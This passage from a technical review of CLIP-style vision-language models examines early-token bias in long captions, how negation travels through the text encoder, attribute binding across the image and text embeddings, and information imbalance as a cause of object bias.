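Retrieval got worse in all four models. The drop was moderate for CLIP and OpenCLIP, but large for SigLIP and SigLIP 2 after only one or two extra sentences. With four or five extra sentences, some descriptions probably exceeded SigLIP's limit of 64 tokens, but that can't explain the early drop.

Swapping the two sentences also hurt all four models on DOCCI, SigLIP 2 the most, with a loss of 8.5 points. On Urban1k, a set of 1,000 street scenes, the same swap barely affected OpenAI CLIP, which gained 0.1 points when searching for pictures by caption and lost 1.3 when searching for captions by picture. CLIP still used the second sentence there, because deleting it lowered the score for finding captions by 21.5 points. The padding experiment is a cleaner test of position, because a swap also makes the text less coherent when the second sentence may refer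 back to the first.

*A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024), a study of image generators, attributes a similar imbalance to the causal mask, because the earliest words can influence every later token. The mask may well contribute, but it can't be the whole cause, because SigLIP's text encoder has no causal mask and was more sensitive to position than CLIP's.

The training captions are a more likely cause. All four models learned mostly from single sentences, and captions in the standard COCO set average 13.5 tokens. The text encoders therefore rarely had to use a token at position 40 or 60.

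### Long-CLIP and the summary sentence

Training on longer captions helps, but it introduces a new shortcut. Long-CLIP, an earlier method for adapting CLIP to long texts, extends the limit from 77 tokens to 248. It keeps the first 20 position vectors and stretches the other 57 by a factor of four (20 + 57 × 4 = 248). Fine-tuning then uses about 1.2 million pictures whose captions average 169 tokens. One loss matches the picture to the whole caption, and another matches a simplified version of the image embedding to the first sentence.

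In these captions, the first sentence usually sums up the picture and the rest adds details. A model can match most pairs from the summary alone, so it may never learn to use the details. Lavoie and colleagues found signs of this in Long-CLIP. For matching pairs, its average similarity was 0.320 with the summary alone and 0.308 with the full caption, so adding correct details made the match slightly worse.

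They then edited the captions in DOCCI. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered Long-CLIP's retrieval by 9.7 points, and deleting the first sentence lowered it by 17.1. The swap is the better measure of the bias because it keeps every word. Deleting the opening summary also removes information, which would hurt any model.

Their fix, DeBias-CLIP, changes only the training captions and adds no parameters. The full caption stays as it was. For the second loss, the method

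1. drops the summary sentence,
2. picks a random number of the remaining sentences, in random order, and
3. moves a random amount of the padding from the end of the sequence to just after the start token.

A caption with four sentences might become the sequence start token, padding, sentence 4, sentence 2, end-of-text token, padding. This places words at late positions too, and the encoder has to match the text to the picture without the summary. The second loss has a small weight because retrieval of both short and long captions got worse when the weight rose above 0.25.

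The table shows the share of captions for which the correct image ranked first as the changes are added one at a time for ViT-B/16. COCO and Flickr30k have short captions, while Urban1k and DOCCI have long ones.

| Retrieval (%) | COCO | Flickr30k | Urban1k | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP | 40.4 | 34.1 | 79.5 | 71.4 |
| Trained for three epochs instead of one | 40.6 | 33.9 | 82.7 | 75.2 |
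| Summary dropped | 42.2 | 35.7 | 92.6 | **80.9** |
| Sentences sampled at random | 41.9 | 35.8 | 92.5 | 80.8 |
| Padding moved forward | **43.0** | **36.6** | **93.0** | 79.7 |

Dropping the summary accounts for most of the gain on long captions. Moving the padding helps mainly with short captions and lowers the DOCCI score by about a point.

DeBias-CLIP also depends less on the order of sentences. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowers the score by 3.5 points instead of 9.7. In versions that start from SigLIP and SigLIP 2, the swap still lowers it by 6.1 and 6.5 points, so some of the bias from their original training remains.

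Lavoie and colleagues measured how strongly the end-of-text token in the last layer attends to each position, using the scores before the softmax. In Long-CLIP, these scores peak at the first words and fall steadily after about ten positions. In DeBias-CLIP, they stay almost level along the caption, and after the softmax some attention moves from the first few words to the rest. The start token, which they left out of this comparison, still gets far more attention than any word.

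The flatter curve is associated with better use of late words, but the measurement can't establish that one causes the other. When the researchers swapped the first and fourth sentences, early positions still received higher scores, but the summary also received a higher score in its new position. Attention in these models therefore depends on both a sentence's position and its content.

Two changes to the architecture did much less to reduce the early-token bias. TULIP, another long-caption model, encodes relative instead of absolute positions. Its ViT-L version still lost 7.3 points when the first and fourth sentences were swapped, compared with 2.0 for a DeBias-CLIP of the same size. The other change averages all the token states into the embedding, so that no single token has to collect everything. Long-CLIP lost 11.0 points from the swap with averaging and 10.4 without it, so the bias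 evidently doesn't come from a bottleneck at the end-of-text token.

### The path of the word "no"

Quantmeyer and colleagues studied the gathering process in more detail by following a single word, "no", which reverses the meaning of a caption. They used the existence task from VALSE, a benchmark that gives the model a picture with a correct caption and a wrong one, called the foil. For a picture of giraffes, the caption is "There are giraffes" and the foil is "There are no giraffes". In about half of the 505 examples, the negation is in the correct caption instead, such as "There are no people" for a picture without people.

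CLIP scored the correct caption higher than the incorrect one (the foil) in only 68.6% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The results below come from the clearly correct cases, where the correct caption led by more than one point on CLIP's scaled similarity. In 81 of these the negation was in the foil, and in 72 it was in the correct caption. In most of the other cases, the two scores were too close to show a clear preference.

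Causal tracing takes one token's state from the run with "no" and substitutes it for the corresponding state in the run without "no". The restored effect is the share of the score difference between the two runs that this substitution reproduces.

Averaged over the examples with the negation in the foil, the effect moves through the encoder as follows (layer 0 stands for the word vectors before any attention):

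| Layers | Tokens whose state restores the effect |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Almost only "no" |
| 4–7 | The full stop and the end-of-text token, about equally |
| 8–12 | Mainly the end-of-text token |

The effect at "no" drops abruptly at layer 4. The information next moves, surprisingly, to the second-to-last token, which in these captions is the full stop. The full stop has no meaning of its own to preserve, but it can attend to the whole sentence, which may make it a convenient place to hold information for a few layers. In the middle layers, no single token restores more than 60% of the effect, so the encoder seems to combine information from several tokens.

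Part of this result follows from the architecture, because the effect of changing any word has to begin at that word and end at the end-of-text token. The informative parts are the timing and the detour through the full stop, and it isn't clear that either is specific to negation. The effect of swapping "red" for "blue" might follow the same path. Quantmeyer and colleagues say that the degree of localisation is hard to interpret without results from other tasks.

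When the negation is in the correct caption, the first token of the subject, such as "people", also matters, especially in the middle layers. Quantmeyer and colleagues speculatively suggest that confirming an absence requires searching the whole picture, so the model may process the subject more deeply. This is hard to reconcile with CLIP's design, because the text encoder has no access to the picture and computes the same states for "There are no people" whether or not people are visible. The difference must come from the wording of the two sets of examples, or from image embeddings that respond differently to the same change in the text.

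### Heads that attend to "no"

Only attention heads can carry information from "no" to later tokens. To find heads that might do this, Quantmeyer and colleagues compared how much attention each head gave to "no" and to "some" in the same position. For each sentence pair, they took the largest difference across all attending tokens, then averaged it over the dataset.

Only 8% of heads had an average difference above 0.1, and most of them were in the early layers. The most selective was head 2 in layer 4, the layer where the effect leaves "no". The full stop attends to "no" through this head, so the two methods agree on the location. On 554 other sentence pairs from CANNOT, a collection of negated sentences, the same head was among the most selective, although head 1 in layer 2 ranked first.

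This attention did not predict whether CLIP got an example right. For every selective head, the correlation between this attention and the correct caption's lead over the foil was between -0.2 and 0.2, and the attention pattern was nearly the same for examples CLIP got right and wrong.

These heads may still matter. If head 2 copies "no" equally well from every caption, its attention hardly varies, so it can't predict success even if success depends on it. The score also depends on the picture, which doesn't affect attention in the text encoder. Pictures with larger subjects tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.32), and accuracy rose to 85% when the subject filled at least a tenth of the image.

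The agreement between the two methods also doesn't prove that head 2 carries the negation, because neither method isolates what a single head copies. Testing this would require intervening on the output of single heads, and that experiment is still missing.

### Later evidence on negation

Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) made the closest attempt so far in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning* (also titled *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging*), the study used above as an example of zero ablation. They compared the head-by-head results for a chest X-ray model with those for two fine-tuned versions of it. In the original, only a few heads affected the similarity score much. In the version trained directly on opposed pairs such as "effusion" and "no effusion", the heads that supported the score clustered in the middle and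 late layers.

These maps come from a single prompt, "No evidence of pleural effusion.", and one X-ray per model. Separating the heads that process "no" from those that process "pleural effusion" would require the same measurement for a prompt in which the effusion is present.

Other follow-ups support this timing. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe to tell 4,000 COCO captions from versions negated by a language model, using only the end-of-text token. In three CLIP models, the probe was at least 99% accurate by layer 4, where the tracing study found that negation reaches that token. It was most accurate in the middle layers. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) found that fine-tuning the text encoder's front layers taught it negation much better than fine-tuning the later ones.

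A probe like this only has to detect that a caption contains a negation, not identify what is missing from the picture, and it may rely on other features of a language model's rewrites, such as length. It can also be highly accurate even if negation changes the embedding very little. *Not Just What's There* (2026) plotted the text features of pairs such as "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman" and found that the features in each pair stay close together. If negation always moved an embedding from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), a probe could detect it every time, but the cosine similarity between the two embeddings would still be 0.995, so CLIP would rank pictures almost identically for both captions.

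Sammani and colleagues tried to make this small signal count for more. They took the probe's direction w in each layer, scaled to length one, and pushed the end-of-text token's state h towards it:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, w$$

They tested the result by searching 25,000 photographs with 900 simple queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. Three sizes of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL judged whether the top-ranked photograph fitted the query and lacked the excluded object.

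| Top result correct (%) | 32B judge | 8B judge | 4B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 44.9 | 46.0 | 46.9 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on 12 million examples | 53.1 | **55.9** | **55.0** |
| Steered CLIP | **54.3** | 53.7 | 54.0 |

Steering improved the top result by 7 to 9 points without fine-tuning. The paper reports that steering beat all the baselines, but for the top result two of the three judges preferred the fine-tuned model. How steering works is also unclear. The direction is the same for "no cashier" and "no umbrella", so it can't specify which object should be absent. It may change how the attention heads in later layers combine "no" with the words around it.

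*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) copied the outputs of single heads from affirmative sentences into negated ones and found that a handful, including head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4, had most of the effect. In CLIP, the equivalent experiment would copy only the output of head 2 in layer 4, at the full stop, from the "no" run into the "some" run for all 153 clearly correct examples. Repeating it with pairs such as "red" and "blue" would show whether the head handles negation specifically or passes on whatever word is in that position.

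## Do image and text embeddings preserve the same information?

Both of CLIP's embeddings record which attribute belongs to which object (binding), but along different directions, so their dot product mostly doesn't reflect it. Researchers disagree about whether aligning the two embeddings better would fix this, or whether one shared space is too limited to represent binding at all. When there are many objects, image embeddings lose the small ones, whereas text embeddings seem to lose mainly the order in which a caption lists them.

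### Two captions with the same words

Binding means representing which attribute belongs to which object. One way to test it is to show CLIP a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle and have it choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, "a blue square and an orange triangle". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, ran this test on three sets of computer-generated pictures. CLEVR shows coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, while PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE show pairs of animals in unnatural colours or materials. CLIP chose the right caption 56% of the time on CLEVR, 51% on PUG:SPAR and 50% on PUG:SPARE, where guessing would give 50%.

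Results like these have led researchers to call CLIP a bag-of-words model, which treats its input as an unordered set of concepts. But the test compares an image embedding with a text embedding, so it can't show whether the pairing is missing from one of them or present in both but not used by the comparison.

Koishigarina and colleagues therefore tested each encoder separately. For each kind of object, they trained one linear probe on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. The probes for cubes, for example, had to predict the cube's colour in a scene with two objects.

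| Probe accuracy on new scenes, ViT-L/14 (%) | Images | Captions | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| PUG:SPAR | 99 | 99 | 25 |
| PUG:SPARE | 95 | 100 | 12 |

PUG:SPAR contains a shortcut, because the animal on the left is always blue or grass-covered and the one on the right is always red or stone. Accuracy hardly dropped on PUG:SPARE, which was created to remove this shortcut. Smaller encoders did slightly worse on images, with 90% to 91% accuracy on CLEVR.

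The test scenes were new combinations of colour-object pairs that had appeared in training, since the probe for cubes can only learn to answer "red" if it has seen red cubes. For example, a test scene might combine a red cube with a blue sphere for the first time, after each had appeared in other scenes. The results therefore don't show that the embeddings bind colours to objects in a way that extends to unseen pairs.

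### How much could a probe get without binding?

Random guessing is too low a baseline. Suppose a CLEVR embedding held only the list of colours in the scene. A probe would then only have to choose between two colours, and in one scene in eight both objects have the same colour. Its expected accuracy would be 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2, or about 56%, compared with 12% for random guessing.

As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues also reset CLIP's encoders to random weights and trained them to report which colours were present, without linking the colours to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for captions. They take the gap between these scores and CLIP's as confirmation that bag-of-words models lack the structure needed for binding. But both scores are above 56%, so the control encoders evidently preserved some of the pairing even though their training did not reward it.

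This matters most for captions. The text probes score a perfect 100 points, so the pairing can be read from the embedding, but 85 of those points don't require CLIP's training. The image result is more informative about what CLIP learned because the gap there is 30 points, compared with 15 for text.

The encoders differ more in crowded scenes. As the number of objects in CLEVR scenes rose from two to ten, the accuracy of image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%, while that of text probes stayed above 80%. Scoring also became stricter as objects were added, because a scene with ten objects and only three shapes may contain several cubes, and a prediction counted as correct only if it included all their colours. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that captions are easier because each object has its own tokens, whereas objects in a picture can overlap.

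A search task gives further evidence that the image encoder binds colors to shapes. Every picture showed green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained one red sphere. Since every picture had red objects and spheres, only the combination set the two groups apart. Linear classifiers on the image embeddings detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own comparison with captions stayed at chance. An embedding with exact counts could solve the task without binding, because the number of red objects plus the number of spheres exceeds the total by one when a red sphere is present, but CLIP is unlikely to count 35 objects that precisely.

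The text encoder may begin pairing attributes with objects in its first layer. *TIE* (2026), a study of image generators, found that first-layer attention between an attribute's token and an object's token correlates with whether the two belong together. However, the similarities and distances between the tokens' final states overlapped for right and wrong pairs. This overlap is compatible with the probe results because those concern the end-of-text token, and because a cosine similarity depends on every coordinate, while a probe can pick out the few that carry the pairing.

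### A linear map between the encoders

The dot product of the image and text embeddings can miss the pairing even if both embeddings contain it. Suppose the first coordinate represents what the correct and swapped captions have in common, the image encoder stores the pairing in the second coordinate, and the text encoder stores it in the third. Using invented values, the picture's embedding is (1, 0.3, 0).

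| | Text embedding | Dot product with the picture | After moving coordinate 3 to coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct caption | (1, 0, 0.3) | 1 | **1.09** |
| Swapped caption | (1, 0, −0.3) | 1 | 0.91 |

The original scores are tied, although each embedding contains the answer. Koishigarina and colleagues looked for such a correction by training a single matrix A with both encoders frozen. The score for image embedding v and text embedding t becomes

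$$s(v,t) = v\cdot (A\,t)$$

Training starts with A as the identity matrix, which leaves the embeddings unchanged. It uses CLIP's matching loss, with swapped captions as additional wrong answers.

| Right caption chosen on new scenes (%) | Original CLIP | With the linear map | Encoders fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58 | 95 | 100 |
| PUG:SPAR | 53 | 97 | 100 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 94 | 100 |

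The map recovers most of what fine-tuning achieves, with about 590,000 trained parameters instead of 428 million. Without the swapped captions, accuracy was still 95% on CLEVR and 90% on PUG:SPARE.

The probes' weights also indicate a difference in direction. Before the correction, the image and text probes' weights had cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.20. After the team applied the map to the text embeddings and retrained the probes, the similarities rose to 0.65–0.78.

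The repair is less complete for real captions. On the part of SugarCrepe that swaps words within a caption, a map trained on COCO raised ViT-B/32's accuracy from 62% to 74%, while one trained on CC3M raised it to 68%. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP whose encoders were fine-tuned with shuffled captions, scored 75%.

The largest gains came on word-order tests from ARO, another benchmark, but are harder to interpret. On one test, the map A raised accuracy from 60% to 84%, while a map trained without shuffled captions scored only 42%. Image embeddings all share a common component, so A can learn to lower the score of any badly ordered sentence regardless of the picture, which would improve word-order results without any binding. This shortcut doesn't work on CLEVR, where "blue cube and red sphere" is as well formed as "red cube and blue sphere". SugarCrepe's wrong captions are also fluent, which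 makes it a better test than ARO.

### Large objects and first-mentioned objects

Binding probes test for information about an object known to be present. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) instead tested which objects can be identified from an embedding. They built ComCO, a set of about 190,000 rendered pictures of two to five everyday objects from a list of 72, with captions such as "pizza and apple and desk". In the image experiments, one object in each picture was much larger than the others.

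For images, the team trained one linear classifier to name the large object and others to name the small ones. With two objects, the classifiers for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 identified the large object 99.8% of the time and the small one 41.3% of the time. With five objects, they identified the large one 100% of the time and the small ones between 15% and 20% of the time.

A second experiment compared the embedding of each picture with those of single-object pictures. When the closest match to a three-object picture was one of its own objects, it was the large object in 74% of cases and each small one in about 13%. Some researchers object to comparing CLIP's image embeddings with one another, since its training loss only compares images with captions. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) argues that the usual evidence for this objection is unreliable. The preference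 for large objects also appeared in the classifier results, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled.

Abbasi and colleagues attribute the preference for large objects to the number of patches an object covers. In 8,000 pictures, the class token gave more total attention to the large object than to the small ones. Attention spread evenly over the patches would produce the same result, so this doesn't show that the heads give large objects more attention per patch.

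For captions, the team trained a separate classifier for each position in the list. A diagram in the paper shows accuracies of 99%, 21% and 20% for the three objects in a caption, but none of the three-object results in the full tables match it. The results for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on ComCO are less extreme:

| Objects in the caption | First (%) | Middle (%) | Last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.9 | – | 96.7 |
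| 3 | 90.9 | 49.7 | 83.5 |
| 4 | 87.2 | 30.6, 31.7 | 74.5 |
| 5 | 86.1 | 22.1, 19.4, 28.0 | 68.4 |

In this model, accuracy is highest for the first object, second highest for the last, and lowest for the middle ones. SigLIP's accuracy instead falls steadily through a list of four objects, from 97.3% for the first to 5.8% for the last.

An embedding can preserve every object in a caption but represent some more strongly than others. With two objects, the classifiers named both almost equally well. But the single-object caption most similar to the whole caption described the first object 66% of the time and the second 34%. CLIP matches captions to pictures by similarity, so this imbalance can affect its answers even when no object is missing from the embedding.

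### Low object scores and high binding scores

These low accuracies can coexist with the binding probes' nearly perfect ones because the classifiers had different tasks. In Koishigarina and colleagues' experiment, the probe for cubes only had to pick one of eight colours, and the order of the caption didn't matter. Abbasi and colleagues' classifier for the second position had to identify which of 72 possible objects came second in the caption.

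An embedding could therefore contain every object and still do badly on the position test. If a text embedding recorded which objects the caption mentions and which came first, but not the order of the rest, guessing among the rest would be right 50% of the time for captions with three objects, 33% with four and 25% with five. The middle positions in the table average 50%, 31% and 23%, which suggests that the embedding has lost the order of the middle objects more than the objects themselves. Accuracy for the last object is higher than guessing would give, so some information about order survives. SigLIP's 5.8% for the fourth object is far below the 33% from guessing, so lost order can't fully explain its results.

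Another experiment by Abbasi and colleagues supports this reading. They repeated the test with a long template that describes a "stunning" first object, a "mesmerizing" second one and an "enchanting" third. Naming the second object then amounts to naming the mesmerizing one, which is a binding task. They describe the results as similar to those for short captions, but accuracy for the second of three objects rose from 49.7% to 96.4%. With five objects in the long template, however, accuracy for the last one was 1.2%, about the same as guessing among 72.

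A direct test would be to train classifiers to decide whether a caption mentions a desk in any position. If lost order is the explanation, these classifiers should be accurate wherever the desk is mentioned.

Lost order can't explain the image results for two objects. The picture contains only one small object, so the classifier doesn't need to work out which small object to name, yet it fails more than half the time. The binding experiments avoided this problem because they used few kinds of object and didn't deliberately make one object dominate the picture. The image embedding thus has a gap for small objects that the binding probes weren't designed to detect.

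The two preferences interact when CLIP matches pictures to captions. In one test, OpenAI's CLIP chose the correct caption 99.6% of the time when that caption named the largest object first and the wrong caption began with an object that wasn't in the picture. Accuracy fell to 52.2% when the correct caption named the largest object last and the wrong caption ended with the absent object. On COCO photographs, the same change lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 26.4%, so CLIP usually preferred the wrong caption. In the paper's COCO example, the dog that dominates the picture comes first in the wrong caption and last in the correct one.

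Abbasi and colleagues think the text encoder learned its preference for the first object from the image encoder. In a sample of 200,000 LAION pairs, captions tended to mention the largest object early. The preference for the first object also grew as training went from 2 billion to 10 billion samples. A CLIP model whose text encoder reads in both directions had the same preference, which is further evidence that the causal mask isn't the only cause. Two sentence encoders trained only on text favoured the last object instead. These results fit the proposed explanation, but the text encoder could also have learned directly from the captions that early words identify the picture best.

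They also prove that contrastive training can tolerate an incomplete text encoder. If a caption describes d independent features and both encoders drop the same k of them, the loss approaches that of complete encoders as d grows and k stays fixed. The proof has little bearing on short captions, because it relies on k becoming a negligible share of d, and dropping one object from a list of three removes a third of the content.

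### Is one shared space enough?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no model can both recognise objects and correctly represent which attributes belong to which objects (binding) if it turns each input into a single unit vector and compares vectors by cosine similarity. They therefore reject the idea that CLIP only needs better alignment.

1. A picture of objects x and y should be similar to pictures of each object alone and dissimilar to everything else. The vector that does this best is the rescaled sum of i(x) and i(y).
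2. Object x with attribute a should stay close to x but move towards the word for a. The paper writes this as $i(x_a) = (1-\delta)\,i(x) + p\,t(a)$, where δ is small and p sets the strength of the attribute.
3. Adding two such objects gives

$$i(x_a, y_b) \;\propto\; (1-\delta)\,\big(i(x)+i(y)\big) + p\,t(a) + q\,t(b)$$

The right-hand side is the same if x has attribute b and y has attribute a, so a red cube with a blue sphere would have the same embedding as a blue cube with a red sphere. Kang and colleagues conclude that retraining, fine-tuning or re-projecting the embeddings cannot solve this problem.

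The argument depends on the second step, which assumes that "red" adds the same vector to every object. An additional coordinate for the pairing is enough to avoid the conclusion (the values are invented):

| | Cube | Sphere | Red | Blue | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Blue sphere | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Sum** | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.2** |
| Blue cube | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
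| Red sphere | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **Sum** | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | **−0.2** |

Without the last column, the two sums are identical, as in the proof. With it, their cosine similarity is 0.96. This satisfies the paper's condition for scenes with swapped attributes, which only requires a similarity below 1. The objects remain just as easy to recognise. If captions used the same five coordinates, CLIP would rank the correct caption above the swapped one. At CLIP's maximum scaling factor of 100, the similarity gap of about 0.036 would make the correct caption roughly 37 times as likely as the swapped one.

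Kang and colleagues consider a weaker version of this objection. They add random noise to the formula in the second step and find that the similarity between the two scenes stays close to 1. But a small difference is enough to rank captions if it is consistent and both encoders represent it the same way.

Koishigarina and colleagues' results also contradict the strong claim. Their fine-tuned CLIP picked the right caption every time on all three sets, and applying a single matrix to the text embeddings gave 94% to 97% accuracy. One vector per input is enough to identify the right caption, at least for scenes with two objects and a few colours.

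However, the problem may be harder to fix than the word "misalignment" implies. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) found that CLIP's embedding of a scene breaks down into a sum of object representations, which agrees with the first step of the proof. But CLIP combines a colour and a shape into an object representation in such a complex way that a simple neural network couldn't reproduce it. The paper argues that this keeps CLIP from generalising to unseen objects and makes it hard for the two encoders to learn the same way of combining concepts. In the example above, every new colour–shape pair would need its own entry in the last column, and both encoders would have to learn the same entry.

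The geometry may therefore make binding hard to learn but not impossible. One could test this by training Koishigarina and colleagues' linear map on some kinds of object and evaluating it on others. They tested the map on new scenes, but only with objects and colours that had appeared in training.

Kang and colleagues' own remedy keeps the individual tokens. It compares every caption token with every patch token, and a small convolutional network scores the resulting grid of similarities. This raised accuracy from 63.1% to 95.7% on a two-choice colour test, and from 20.2% to 39.9% on CLEVR-bind, a harder test where guessing would score 25%.

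These gains show that the tokens contain useful information, but they don't show that the embeddings lack it. To support that stronger claim, the team trained a small network to score pairs of embeddings directly. The network performed at chance on WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations, but the paper reports no such experiment for binding. A small transformer with access to the full grid also did little better than chance on WhatsUp, at 29.4%, so a scorer can fail even when the information is available.

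### Left and right in a toy model

Kang and colleagues extend their proof to spatial relations such as "left of". In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained a very small model that learns one such relation and examined how its heads do it. Each "image" is a row of ten pixels with one or two objects, and the captions for two objects have the form "17 is on the left of 19", where the numbers stand for kinds of object. The model uses CLIP's loss and cosine similarity. When trained on enough kinds of object, it also matched captions to images of pairs it had never seen together.

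The analysis used encoders reduced to one attention layer with four heads and no MLP. One image head gave most of its attention to the object on the right, whichever object that was. One text head attended more to the first-mentioned object, which is always the one on the left in these captions. Both encoders treat the left and right positions differently, and without such an asymmetry neither could distinguish "17 left of 19" from "19 left of 17".

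The preference in the image encoder comes from position. With E for the tokens' content vectors and P for their position vectors, the main part of the attention score before the softmax splits into four terms:

$$(E+P)\,W\,(E+P)^{\top} = EWE^{\top} + EWP^{\top} + PWE^{\top} + PWP^{\top}$$

W combines the head's query and key matrices. In the right-favouring head, the second term rises steadily from left to right. As an invented example, suppose it adds 0.1 per pixel, and the content of objects A and B adds 0.2 and 0.5. With B at pixel 3 and A at pixel 8, B scores 0.8 and A scores 1.0. If they swap places, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1.3. The object on the right scores higher both times, although B's content adds more than A's.

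Yamamoto and colleagues then set this term to zero in all four image heads. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell to nearly 50%, because the model could still identify the two objects but not their order. This is good causal evidence for the image encoder, but the evidence for the text encoder consists only of attention patterns.

The two encoders' input vectors for the same object had little similarity at first. After the team fitted a rotation on 15 kinds of object, the vectors for the five kinds not used in the fitting also aligned much better. This rotation applies to the input vectors, whereas Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix applies to the final embeddings. Still, the result shows that two encoders can arrange the same concepts in similar ways along different directions.

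A larger model might use another mechanism. The team found the same rising attention term in pictures of 4 × 4 pixels, but did not test a CLIP model trained on photographs. Even in the toy setting, a one-layer text encoder failed when captions could use both "left of" and "right of". With a second layer, it succeeded, but the team could not explain how it distinguished the four possible sentences.

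### Heads that serve both encoders

*Learning Visual Representation from Modality-Shared Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduces MS-CLIP, which makes the two encoders similar by using the same attention and MLP weights for pictures and captions in all 12 layers. The input layers, output projections and layer normalisation remain separate, and the model processes a picture and its caption in separate runs.

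Sharing weights between the image and text encoders did not reduce accuracy. MS-CLIP scored 33.0% on ImageNet after training on 22 million pairs, while an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data scored 32.2%. MS-CLIP also had fewer parameters, 126 million instead of 151 million. Sharing the layer normalisation as well lowered its score to 28.4%. Images and text can therefore use largely the same operations, provided that each has its own layer normalisation.

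You and colleagues examined where individual heads attend in an extended version of the model. For a photograph of cats, one head in the ninth layer attended most from the class token to the region with a cat. When the same head processed the caption, it attended most from the end-of-text token to the word "cats". The same parameters can thus select a concept in both an image and its caption.

The example comes from a few attention maps, and the two encoders share the head only by design. It doesn't show that the separate encoders of ordinary CLIP develop matching heads. Researchers could look for such pairs by comparing what each encoder's heads contribute to the shared space for the same concept. Koishigarina and colleagues' results suggest allowing for a linear map between the two sets of outputs, since the outputs of heads with the same function may point in different directions.

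## Why do the two encoders become asymmetric?

A photograph of a dog on a beach shows the dog's colour, the weather and the shape of the waves, but its caption may say only "my dog at the beach". In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) call this difference information imbalance. They argue that it causes both CLIP's modality gap and its object bias, meaning that its embeddings represent objects more strongly than attributes such as colour. Their evidence is good for object bias but more mixed for the gap. Later experiments produced a gap between two encoders whose inputs were equally informative, and nearly removed CLIP's gap without changing the captions.

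### Matching a caption the encoder can't read

The image encoder has to embed a picture without any information about which details its caption mentions. The text encoder has an easier task, because whatever a caption mentions is usually visible in the picture.

Suppose every picture shows a digit with five attributes (thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour), and every caption names the digit and one attribute chosen at random, as in "5-large". Each attribute then has a probability of 1/5 of being mentioned. Suppose also that each of the six factors has its own coordinate, and that text embeddings give equal weight, 0.71, to the digit and the named attribute. The image encoder has to choose weights that work for all five possible captions:

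| Image embedding | Weight of the digit | Weight of each attribute | Similarity to the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factors equal | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Digit only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Digit five times as strong | 0.91 | 0.18 | **0.77** |

The best weights are proportional to how often captions mention each factor, so the image embedding becomes biased towards the digit. Even these weights only reach 0.77. To reach 1, the image encoder would need information about which attribute the caption mentions.

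Matching images and captions would have perfect similarity if both encoders ignored the attributes, but the contrastive loss also requires the encoders to tell different pairs apart. In a batch of 128, about 13 pictures show each digit, and only the attributes distinguish pictures of the same digit.

### Object bias follows the captions

Earlier work had inferred object bias from CLIP's poor results on attribute tasks, which may simply be harder. Schrodi and colleagues instead measure it from the embeddings, with the Matching Object Attribute Distance (MOAD). For images,

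$$\mathrm{MOAD} = \frac{1}{2|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\left(s_o^{+}-s_o^{-}\right)-\frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\left(s_a^{+}-s_a^{-}\right)$$

O is the set of objects and A is the set of attributes. For an object o, s⁺ is the average cosine similarity between two images that both show it, and s⁻ is the average similarity between an image that shows it and one that doesn't. The attribute terms are defined the same way. As an invented example, if sharing an object raises similarity from 0.2 to 0.6 and sharing an attribute raises it from 0.3 to 0.4, MOAD is (0.4 − 0.1)/2 = 0.15. A positive value means a bias towards objects. The same formula applied to captions measures the text encoder's bias.

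Most of the 98 pretrained models that Schrodi and colleagues examined, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, had a positive bias score. Models trained on more than 140 million pairs tended to be less biased than those trained on fewer. Lower bias was not associated with better attribute recognition, but models that were better at recognising objects were usually better at recognising attributes too.

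To find the cause, the team built a dataset of digits like the one in the example and trained small CLIP models on it, varying which factor every caption mentioned. Each model became biased towards the factor its captions always mentioned, such as colour. The bias was stronger in the image encoder than in the text encoder, as the account predicts.

Word frequency doesn't explain the bias. In LAION-2B's captions, attribute words are more common than object words, yet models trained on such data still favour objects. The team also varied frequency directly. When all words were equally common but only the digit was named in every caption, the image encoder's MOAD was between 0.34 and 0.41, depending on the embedding size. When every caption named all six factors, each of the two swelling labels appeared in half the captions and each digit in only a tenth. MOAD fell to between 0.14 and 0.22 but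 stayed positive.

That remaining bias can't come from incomplete captions, because these captions left nothing out. Perhaps the digit still gets more weight because it has ten possible values, so it rules out more wrong captions than an attribute with two values.

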